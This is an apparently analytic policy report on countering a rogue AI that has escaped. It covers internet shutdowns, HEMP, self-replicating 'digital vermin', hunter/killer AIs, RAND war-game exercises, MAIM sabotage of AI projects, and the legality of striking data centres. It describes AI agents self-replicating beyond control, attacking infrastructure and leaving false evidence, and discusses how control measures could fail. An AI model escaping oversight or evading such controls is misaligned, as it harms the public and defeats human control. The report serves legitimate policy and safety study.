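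Meanwhile the shutdown would harm people, because payments, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and armed forces all use the internet. Gruetzemacher warns that disruption lasting days could cause enormous shocks to supply chains, including those for food and medicine. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* describes a smaller disruption in 2024, when a faulty software update from a single cybersecurity company grounded flights and affected hospitals around the world, even though the internet was still working. Gruetzemacher proposes that the threshold for using a measure should be damage from the AI roughly equal to the damage the measure itself would do. That rule is sensible, but officials would have to guess both amounts during the emergency.

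### Sending other AI against it

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than HEMP or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would deny the rogue AI computing power. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto new computers and modify themselves to suit each one. In Vermeer's version, they would use up processor time on useless calculations wherever the AI had spread. Criminals use similar malware to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The vermin would slow down the computers' normal work as well as the AI, and some of those computers would belong to hospitals or power companies.

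The vermin would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis, though Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the AI might discover it and use it against the vermin. Without one, the government would be releasing a program that copies and modifies itself and that nobody could reliably recall. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that no single off switch exists for an AI agent once it starts replicating beyond the machines where it was launched, and the same would be true of an agent that a government released for a good reason.

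The other kind of tool is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. According to Vermeer, restrictions that kept the hunter obedient might leave it too weak to defeat an unrestricted opponent. Gruetzemacher also thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. However, the hunter could openly use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions, if more computing power does make an AI more capable.

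The hunter could itself escape control, or the rogue AI could take it over. Vox compares the risk to the release of cane toads in Australia in the 1930s. The toads did little to the beetles they were supposed to eat, and they killed many other animals. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to keep AI in check.

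Companies are developing related tools for their own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring others. OpenAI owns the machines involved, so its monitor doesn't have to break into anything or copy itself anywhere. A hunter would have to do both, on computers whose owners had not agreed to it, so success at OpenAI would be weak evidence that a hunter could clear the internet.

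### Combining the measures

Vermeer doesn't think any of the three options would be enough alone, and he suggests layering them. In his example, AI tools attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown then limits its ability to spread and coordinate, and HEMP is the last resort. But the layers could interfere with one another. A hunter needs the network to reach other computers, so a shutdown would obstruct it too, and HEMP might destroy the data centres it runs on. Gruetzemacher would rather use a hunter after containment, because a hunter cannot immediately cut the rogue AI off from computing power or networks. That order would give the rogue AI less time to spread, but engineers might then have to install the hunter at each site before reconnecting it.

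Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He says governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters more because there would probably be no remedy. He told Vox that he considers an extinction-scale AI catastrophe improbable, but loss of control likely enough to prepare for.

The case for planning ahead is strong because several obstacles come from Vermeer's requirement that the United States act alone and at once. If other governments had agreed to a procedure beforehand, foreign ownership of networks would be less of a barrier, and each country could act on its own territory with less risk of alarming the others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which players also wanted a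 detailed response plan before a crisis. Vermeer co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Agreements would leave some technical problems unsolved, since the AI could still store addresses and use private links.

### What if the AI is weaker, less widespread or caught early?

A worldwide internet shutdown would be most likely to stop less capable AI systems, which mostly don't warrant one. Many of the obstacles to a shutdown arise only if the AI is clever enough to get around it. A less capable AI might rely on domain names and ordinary routes, and stop spreading when they failed. But it would usually do less damage too, so officials could hardly justify cutting off hospitals and banks to stop it.

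A large number of modestly capable agents could be an exception. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six to twelve months, according to Gulf News. He also warned that a network of AI bots linked by malware could cause billions of dollars in damage. A long worldwide outage could easily cost more. Others doubt that recent events point towards such a takeover. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents in the summer's incidents had done what their training rewarded, in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence. If they are right, better isolation would have prevented the attack at a tiny fraction of the cost of any worldwide measure. But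 isolation would not help against an agent that had already obtained outside hardware, a possibility raised by Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies.

If the AI has not spread far, less destructive measures become possible. Vermeer says that where authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region than to use HEMP. Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response. The lowest affects at most a single facility, the middle restricts data centres, networks and robots more widely, and the highest shuts down power and production. He would reserve the highest level for cases in which people were about to lose control permanently. He doubts that authorities would often need to restrict just two or three data centres, because an AI that had left one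 would probably have spread much further. Barnett is slightly more hopeful about containing leaked weights. If only a limited group had received them, authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, though they would struggle to verify that no other copies existed.

Early detection helps most, since an AI that is still confined to its developer's machines requires none of Vermeer's three options. Stopping it may still take work, because powerful systems run across many computers and, as Axios observes, there is no single plug to pull. For failures that outpace human decisions, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They can act before officials agree on what is happening, and a false alarm at one site does limited harm. He generally opposes automatic triggers for the largest shutdowns, where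 a false alarm could be catastrophic, but he accepts that a default order may be needed when nobody can reach the people in charge. This would be risky, because an AI that could cut those people off might be able to trigger the shutdown itself.

Governments could also limit in advance what a widespread AI could do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher applies their approach to infrastructure. For example, robots could have hardware that stopped them working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from a system under human control. Large power plants could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*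 adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against people who used one to attack. Nobody has shown that such defences would hold against a superintelligence. If they did hold, a government could tolerate surviving copies for longer while it searched for them, and would have less reason to consider a worldwide shutdown.

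## Could force against an AI start a war between states?

Using force against a rogue AI might require a government to act on another state's territory, or in a way that other states could see and feel. Whether that led to war would depend largely on whom each government blamed for the AI's actions and how it interpreted the response. No real case exists, so the closest evidence comes from exercises in which Smith and colleagues at RAND took officials and analysts through an imaginary attack.

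### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

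In the first half of the session, participants had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack before anyone knew who was responsible. The attack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

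The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. Participants saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

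If the United States blamed China for something an AI had done, it would alienate the partner it most needed and might start a war while the AI agents kept spreading. If it blamed an AI for a Chinese attack, it might share details of its damaged networks with China. These risks are a reason to wait for better evidence, but participants also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. They could therefore feel pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

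Participants looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems such as command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures are mostly defensive, and the United States could take most of them at home, but China might still wonder why its rival was suddenly securing its military command systems. Participants also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a show of force for that purpose would be much easier to mistake for preparation for war.

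Once participants knew the agents were rogue, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing should be in place before such a crisis. Some participants wanted rules of engagement for rogue agents written in advance.

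The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would do. The groups were small, and RAND chose many participants for their work or interest in AI policy. The researchers had scripted the answer to the mystery and announced it after a week, whereas real officials might have conflicting reports from several agencies and no final confirmation. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the sessions could not show how Beijing would react. RAND's analysts drew their findings from discussion notes and did not measure whether any response would have worked. They planned later runs in which participants might be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would show whether faster attribution changed their decisions.

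### Finding out who sent the agents

Attribution, establishing who or what carried out an attack, is already difficult when people attack computers, because they can route their traffic through machines in other countries. With AI agents, investigators also have to identify the model and find out whether anyone told it to attack. Identifying the model may not help them much in finding who used it. Anyone could have downloaded an open Chinese model, for example. Even if the agents ran on a Chinese company's own servers, the company might have ordered the attack, lost control of its agents or had its accounts stolen.

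Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to be able to tell an accident from an intentional attack. The best evidence would often be the developer's records of what it had instructed the agents to do, but the suspected state might hold those records. A government that had launched an attack could claim that its AI had escaped, so a government whose AI really had escaped might struggle to convince anyone.

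The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened under much easier conditions. Both companies were willing to investigate, yet OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible only a week after the attack ended, about as long as the game week in RAND's scenario. Some of that summer's incidents also crossed borders. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is a US ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. If US officials had found a Chinese company's agent in an American government system, they would probably have suspected espionage before a malfunction.

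### How a strike could be misread

Even a government that correctly identified a rogue AI would have to convince other states of its intentions when it used force. The problem is most serious with a HEMP attack, because other nuclear powers would see missiles carrying nuclear weapons and might not know where they were going. They could also mistake the pulse for the start of a larger attack, since a state planning a nuclear first strike might well begin by trying to disable its enemy's electronics and communications. Their leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, possibly with damaged communications. This danger would be a strong reason not to use a HEMP attack without the other nuclear powers' agreement, even if the pulse would disable the AI.

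A strike on a foreign data centre would be far smaller, but its purpose could be just as unclear. One building might run an AI company's models as well as services for banks, hospitals and the host state's armed forces. The host government would see an attack on its economy or military, and might not know or believe that a rogue AI was inside. If the attackers first disabled its air defences to protect their aircraft, that would look like preparation for more strikes. Governments also have a recent example of a state hitting such buildings as an act of war, in Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

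Attacking the AI over computer networks could cause similar confusion. If a government released a "hunter/killer" AI to delete copies of the rogue one, other states would find a foreign program breaking into their computers and destroying data. They might reasonably treat it as part of the attack it was meant to stop. Some might respond by disconnecting or attacking the hunter's servers, which would help the rogue AI.

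### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also attack each other's AI projects before any system has escaped. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking one another. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

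Suppose that one state tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case. A state that expects this should hold back from racing for dominance. Their example of how the sabotage might escalate has five levels:

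- Espionage: intelligence agencies spy on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
- Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers steal the weights, make chips fail more often or secretly spoil the training so that the finished model performs poorly.
- Overt cyberattack: hackers delete code or disable cooling systems and nearby power plants.
- Kinetic attack: a state physically attacks data centres or the power plants that supply them.
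- Broader hostilities: a state attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage with less diplomatic fallout. They claim that MAIM is already the "default regime" among the leading AI powers and needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations. In their view, no state can reliably protect a large AI project. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies or saboteurs could still get in.

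"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. It argues that leaving AI unregulated would let dangerous models reach terrorists and hostile states, and that a voluntary halt would collapse because no state could verify that the others had stopped. It also argues that a single US project to build superintelligence would alarm China and typically lead to extreme escalation. The paper's criticism of a halt also applies to MAIM, which works only if states can find out what their rivals are building.

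#### Can rivals see the danger in time?

A large data centre is easy to see from a satellite, but it is hard to tell whether its accelerators are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine code and commands on site, then report only whether the developer had kept to its declared limits, though they acknowledge that this technology is speculative. They are more confident about espionage, and say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies.

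Spies could probably learn that a project existed and roughly how large it was. They would find it much harder to learn that its AI was about to escape, since the developer might not know either. In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff were wrongly reassured about a suspicious run, and a foreign intelligence service reading their messages would have found that reassurance. A state that waited for clear proof would therefore have little protection against loss of control, but one that acted on a project's size alone might attack a harmless project.

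#### Where is the red line?

Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a project can expect to be disabled if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous rival would then set the threshold for an attack, and that threshold could change. AI capabilities also tend to grow by small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that states must make it common knowledge what the stages of escalation are and that they are ready to use them, so that nobody misreads an attack.

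This advice is difficult to reconcile with covert sabotage. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. But a state that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault has received no warning and will not be deterred. If governments came to expect sabotage, one might also mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. States could announce in general terms that they were prepared to sabotage dangerous projects, but admitting to each operation would make it hard to keep their methods secret.

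#### Would the threat be believed?

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks first to stop something its rival is building, and must hope that the rival accepts the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence rather than replace it. The more violent threats would therefore be risky to carry out, because a nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed would still have its nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage between nuclear powers is easier to imagine than an air strike, but it is also more likely to achieve only a delay.

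The historical cases they cite do not strongly support the claim that states will act. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Their example of successful covert sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, but Iran continued enriching afterwards. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that a weaker state's AI project might be in real danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other.

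#### Could it make AI projects harder to control?

A government that feared sabotage might spread its chips over many sites, hide them or guard them with more automated defences. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee such attempts and recommend an understanding that states will not fortify their large data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But governments would have to trust each other a good deal to leave their most valuable AI projects exposed, and the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002.

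Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. They hope the danger of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, and that inspections would later allow AI to develop more safely. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because mutual vulnerability helped bring about nuclear arms control. Their claim that MAIM already exists is weaker. States can sabotage one another's AI projects, but deterrence would also require them to know when their rivals would do so and to change their plans as a result.

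### Preventing a dangerous AI and fighting one that is loose

MAIM is mainly a plan for preventing a dangerous AI from being built, which is a different task from using force against one that has escaped. Before training ends, the target is usually a known project that belongs to a state. Delaying the project counts as success, and the attacker may have months to choose a method. Once an AI has escaped, its copies may be somewhere else, and more could spread if the attacker takes even a few hours to respond.

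The politics also differ, because preventive sabotage sets a government that wants the AI against one that is trying to stop it. If the AI has escaped both governments' control, they have a common enemy, and the state where it is running may ask for help or shut down the computers itself. RAND's participants turned to China for this reason once they knew that the agents were rogue.

Preparing for preventive sabotage could make this cooperation harder. A government that had suffered years of secret attacks on its data centres would be suspicious if a rival said it had to strike one because of a rogue AI. A government might also conceal an escape, because admitting that its AI was dangerous could invite the attack that MAIM threatens. Sabotage could even contribute to an escape if it damaged the systems that monitored the AI. Stealing weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues include among the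 covert methods, would give someone else a copy of a dangerous model.

A strike on an AI can be hard to classify while it is happening, because the two sides may disagree about both the facts and the attacker's intent. The attacking government might believe that the AI was about to escape, while its rival believed that the AI was safe and that the warning was an excuse to destroy a competitor.

### Warnings, signals and joint action

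The simplest precaution is to tell other states before acting. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that a test would not be mistaken for an attack. A government planning to strike a data centre could similarly name the target, explain its reasons and state that it would attack nothing else. But an AI that could copy itself in a couple of hours might escape before a day's notice ended, and it could move even sooner if it read the message. A shorter warning would protect the operation better but give other states less time to check the claim.

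Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what would count as a serious incident and what evidence they would share. For example, they might agree that a state reporting an escape would hand over samples of the agents' code and the addresses of the machines the agents were using. Other states could then look for the same agents on their own networks. This would be better than relying on the reporting state's word alone, though no government would want to run a rival's code without isolating it first. The agents might also have left false evidence, as some did in July.

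Joint action would reduce the danger of war more than any warning would. If the host state's police shut down the data centre, no foreign aircraft would have to cross its border, and foreign experts could still help verify the shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable an AI project together. Such a switch would need protection from the AI and from misuse by one of its owners. It would work only on the machines connected to it, so it would be more useful before an AI escaped than afterwards.

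All of these arrangements depend on working communications. In one of the RAND exercises, participants pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that the government would need separate, trusted equipment. An AI that could imitate an official's voice or alter messages might do more harm by using a hotline than by cutting it off. Governments would therefore want a second way to confirm urgent messages, perhaps through their embassies.

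### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create an emergency line for AI incidents. Senior officials first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, appeared to favour such a line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. Attendees said the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency line revived in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems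 alarmed both governments.

The United States and China announced the agreement after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents" in otherwise similar words. The governments also established a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

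Analysts who spoke to VOA differed on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more alerts than Chan's, possibly including many about minor break-ins. It would also give earlier warning, whereas the agents might already have spread by the time a hospital had closed. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought both countries' leaders should quickly be told about incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

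Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Those requirements would limit the channel's speed. Although a channel can pass on a warning within minutes, the US government could not have warned China about the July agents before OpenAI or someone else had identified them.

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert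 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, said Xi had called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This was a clear change in tone from the talks in Switzerland. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. After his return, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

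As of December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was operating. Their rivalry could still delay it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Triolo thought an incident channel could remain useful when tensions were high, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Each side will want enough detail to believe a warning, but that detail might reveal how a company's best model works or where its security is weak.

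If the channel comes into use, it would address the problem that troubled RAND's participants most, because an early and credible message could stop one government from blaming the other for an AI's attack. It would be less suited to explaining a military strike, because commanders might detect the strike before any AI specialist could reach them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, which may matter more after a strike. Neither arrangement would reassure Russia, which could also mistake a HEMP attack for a nuclear first strike. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

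## When would force against a rogue AI be lawful and legitimate?

Warning other governments about a strike would not make it lawful. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any other state. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, sets out three exceptions. A state may use force on another's territory if the other state consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. The ban and these exceptions are settled law, but how they apply to a rogue AI is unsettled, because the Charter's drafters had armies in mind and governments still disagree about whether the rules cover attacks by terrorists.

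Suppose copies of a US company's AI model escape and run in a commercial data centre in a second country, the host state. From there they break into hospital networks in a third country, the victim state, where ventilators and drug pumps fail and dozens of patients die. No government ordered the attacks, and the company cannot stop the copies. The victim state has correctly traced the attacks to the data centre, which may be hard in practice, and wants to bomb it.

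### Consent and the Security Council

The host government's consent would solve most of the legal problem. The government could have its police shut down the data centre or invite the victim state's forces to do so, and nobody would need to decide what kind of attacker an AI is. Only the host government can give this consent, not the data centre's owner or the US government, even though the model is American.

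If the host refused, the victim state could go to the Security Council, which may authorise force once it has found a threat to international peace. The threat does not have to come from a state. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though it did not authorise force. It could plausibly reach the same finding about a rogue AI, perhaps even before the AI had attacked anyone. But any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies. Even a willing Council might take days to agree on the facts, while the copies could send their weights elsewhere within hours.

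### Can an AI commit an armed attack?

Without consent or a resolution, the victim state would have to claim self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), a survey of governments' legal positions, found wide agreement that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and deaths. Dozens of deaths in hospitals would probably qualify. It is less certain that the attack would qualify if the copies had only put patient records out of use. Several states would count a severe loss of function as an armed attack, but the Netherlands has cautioned that there is no consensus on attacks that cause no deaths or physical damage.

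The copies might also cause harm through many small attacks. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, would add small attacks together if they came from one originator or from several acting in concert. There is no authoritative answer on whether copies of a model that never communicate with each other count as one originator or as thousands.

States also disagree about who can commit an armed attack. The United States, Germany and Denmark, among others, accept that a non-state group can. Brazil and the 55 members of the African Union hold that the attack must be attributable to a state, and the International Court of Justice has twice suggested the same. France broadly agrees, but has made an exception for Islamic State as a "quasi-state". Under the Brazilian and African view, the victim state would have no right of self-defence in the hospital case,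 because the company's nationality would not make the United States responsible. France says a state is responsible for non-state actors only if they act on its instructions or under its control.

Governments that accept self-defence against non-state groups were thinking of groups of people, such as al-Qaeda, so extending the right to software would require an argument by analogy. In its favour, Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack, and the victim state needs protection just as much whether a terrorist or a program has switched off the ventilators. But unintended harm looks more like an industrial accident, and a country cannot bomb its neighbour's chemical plant because gas is leaking across the border. This comparison is weaker if the AI, unlike a gas leak, keeps choosing new targets and getting around defences. The case for calling a sustained campaign an armed attack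 is therefore reasonable, but a state that relied on it could expect others to protest.

The legal position would be different if a government had deployed the AI. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, sees little doubt that a state breaks Article 2(4) when it uses an AI system to cause forcible effects it intended. He points out that scholars have paid little attention to whether intention is necessary, because a state's intention is usually obvious when it uses conventional weapons. The question would become urgent if a military AI attacked a hospital against its own government's wishes.

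The victim state might instead discover the copies before they had harmed anyone. Most governments that have addressed the point accept a right to act against an imminent attack, though the African Union calls it controversial. In the traditional view, "imminent" means about to happen. Australia allows action earlier, when the attacker is "clearly committed" to an attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. A rogue AI could easily meet the last-chance condition, since it might copy itself out of reach within hours, but it is much harder to prove that a system whose aims nobody knows is clearly committed to an attack. Even Australia's version would not allow a strike on an AI merely because it might become dangerous, and France expressly rejects preventive self-defence.

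### When the host state cannot or will not act

The data centre stands on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. To justify a strike there, the victim state would also need the much disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, as Deeks explains in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state actor may use force on a third state's territory without consent if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. US forces have targeted al-Qaeda and Islamic State in Syria since 2014 against the Syrian government's will, as the Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* recounts.

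*Self-defence and non-state actors* argues that such operations fall within the right of self-defence. Opponents, including France and Brazil, reply that the doctrine has no place in existing international law, according to *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022). Even the United States, the doctrine's most prominent supporter, told a UN group in 2014 that the victim state must first make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain consent, and must try to direct its action only at the non-state actor.

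In the hospital case, a host government that refused to discuss the matter would be unwilling, and one that sent police but had no technicians who could find the copies might be unable. Terranova, writing about terrorists who use AI, would drop "unable" from the doctrine because she predicts that poor countries will often be unable to stop these terrorists and so will lose the protection of their sovereignty. Her objection is even stronger for a rogue AI, since OpenAI needed nine days to find the last running version of a model on its own premises. If inability were enough, almost any country with a data centre might be open to attack. But dropping "unable" would leave the victim state without a lawful military option while a willing host failed and patients kept dying. A narrower rule could require the victim state to offer its own technicians before it declared the host unable.

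Self-defence also has limits that no government disputes. Force must be necessary, so the victim state could not bomb the building if the host was about to disconnect the AI. It must also be proportionate, meaning no greater than the defence requires. Article 51 also requires the state to immediately report its actions to the Security Council.

### The plea of necessity

A state that cannot claim self-defence might admit that it broke a rule but plead necessity. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows this plea only if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The articles, drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are not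 a treaty, but courts treat many of them, including Article 25, as statements of customary law.

The patients' deaths would surely count as a grave peril. But bombing the data centre would probably fail the other conditions, because the host or its electricity company might still be able to act, and the same building might run the host's own emergency services. A more basic obstacle is that, under the articles, necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger, which might be a problem for the United States if its own agencies had been using the model when it escaped.

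Necessity is therefore more useful for measures short of force, such as breaking into the host's servers to delete the copies. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* warns that a state's autonomous cyber tools that have effects in another state may violate its sovereignty, or even the ban on force, and that the thresholds are uncertain. A government that released a "hunter/killer" AI would face this problem in every country the program entered, and would need either consent or a convincing plea of necessity for each.

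### Is a data centre a lawful target?

A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how states fight, regardless of who was right to start. It would probably apply if the victim state bombed the data centre without the host state's consent, since most lawyers would call that an armed conflict between the two states. It would not apply to an ordinary police raid at home, where human rights law restricts killing more tightly. A government fighting only an AI fits the existing categories badly, because an armed conflict inside a country requires the opponent to be an organised armed group, which lawyers have always taken to mean a group of people.

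Attackers may aim only at military objectives. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts most of this definition. A commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, but it could become a military objective if the host's army ran its communications from the building, even if civilians used it too. It is less clear that a rogue AI inside would make it one, because "military action" ordinarily means the action of a party to the conflict. Lawyers might therefore find it easier to justify the strike by pointing to the army's communications than to the AI that was killing patients. A state could argue that the AI's attacks should count as military action, but it would again be arguing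 by analogy.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids commanders to attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) confirms that this rule applies whatever technology is involved. Deaths among the data centre's staff clearly count. If the building also handles emergency calls, people elsewhere may die because ambulances arrive late. Many lawyers would count such deaths if they were foreseeable, but they disagree about how far along the chain of consequences a commander must look. Losing payment systems for an afternoon would carry little weight, since inconvenience and lost income do not traditionally count as civilian harm. A week-long failure would carry more weight if it stopped people buying food and medicine.

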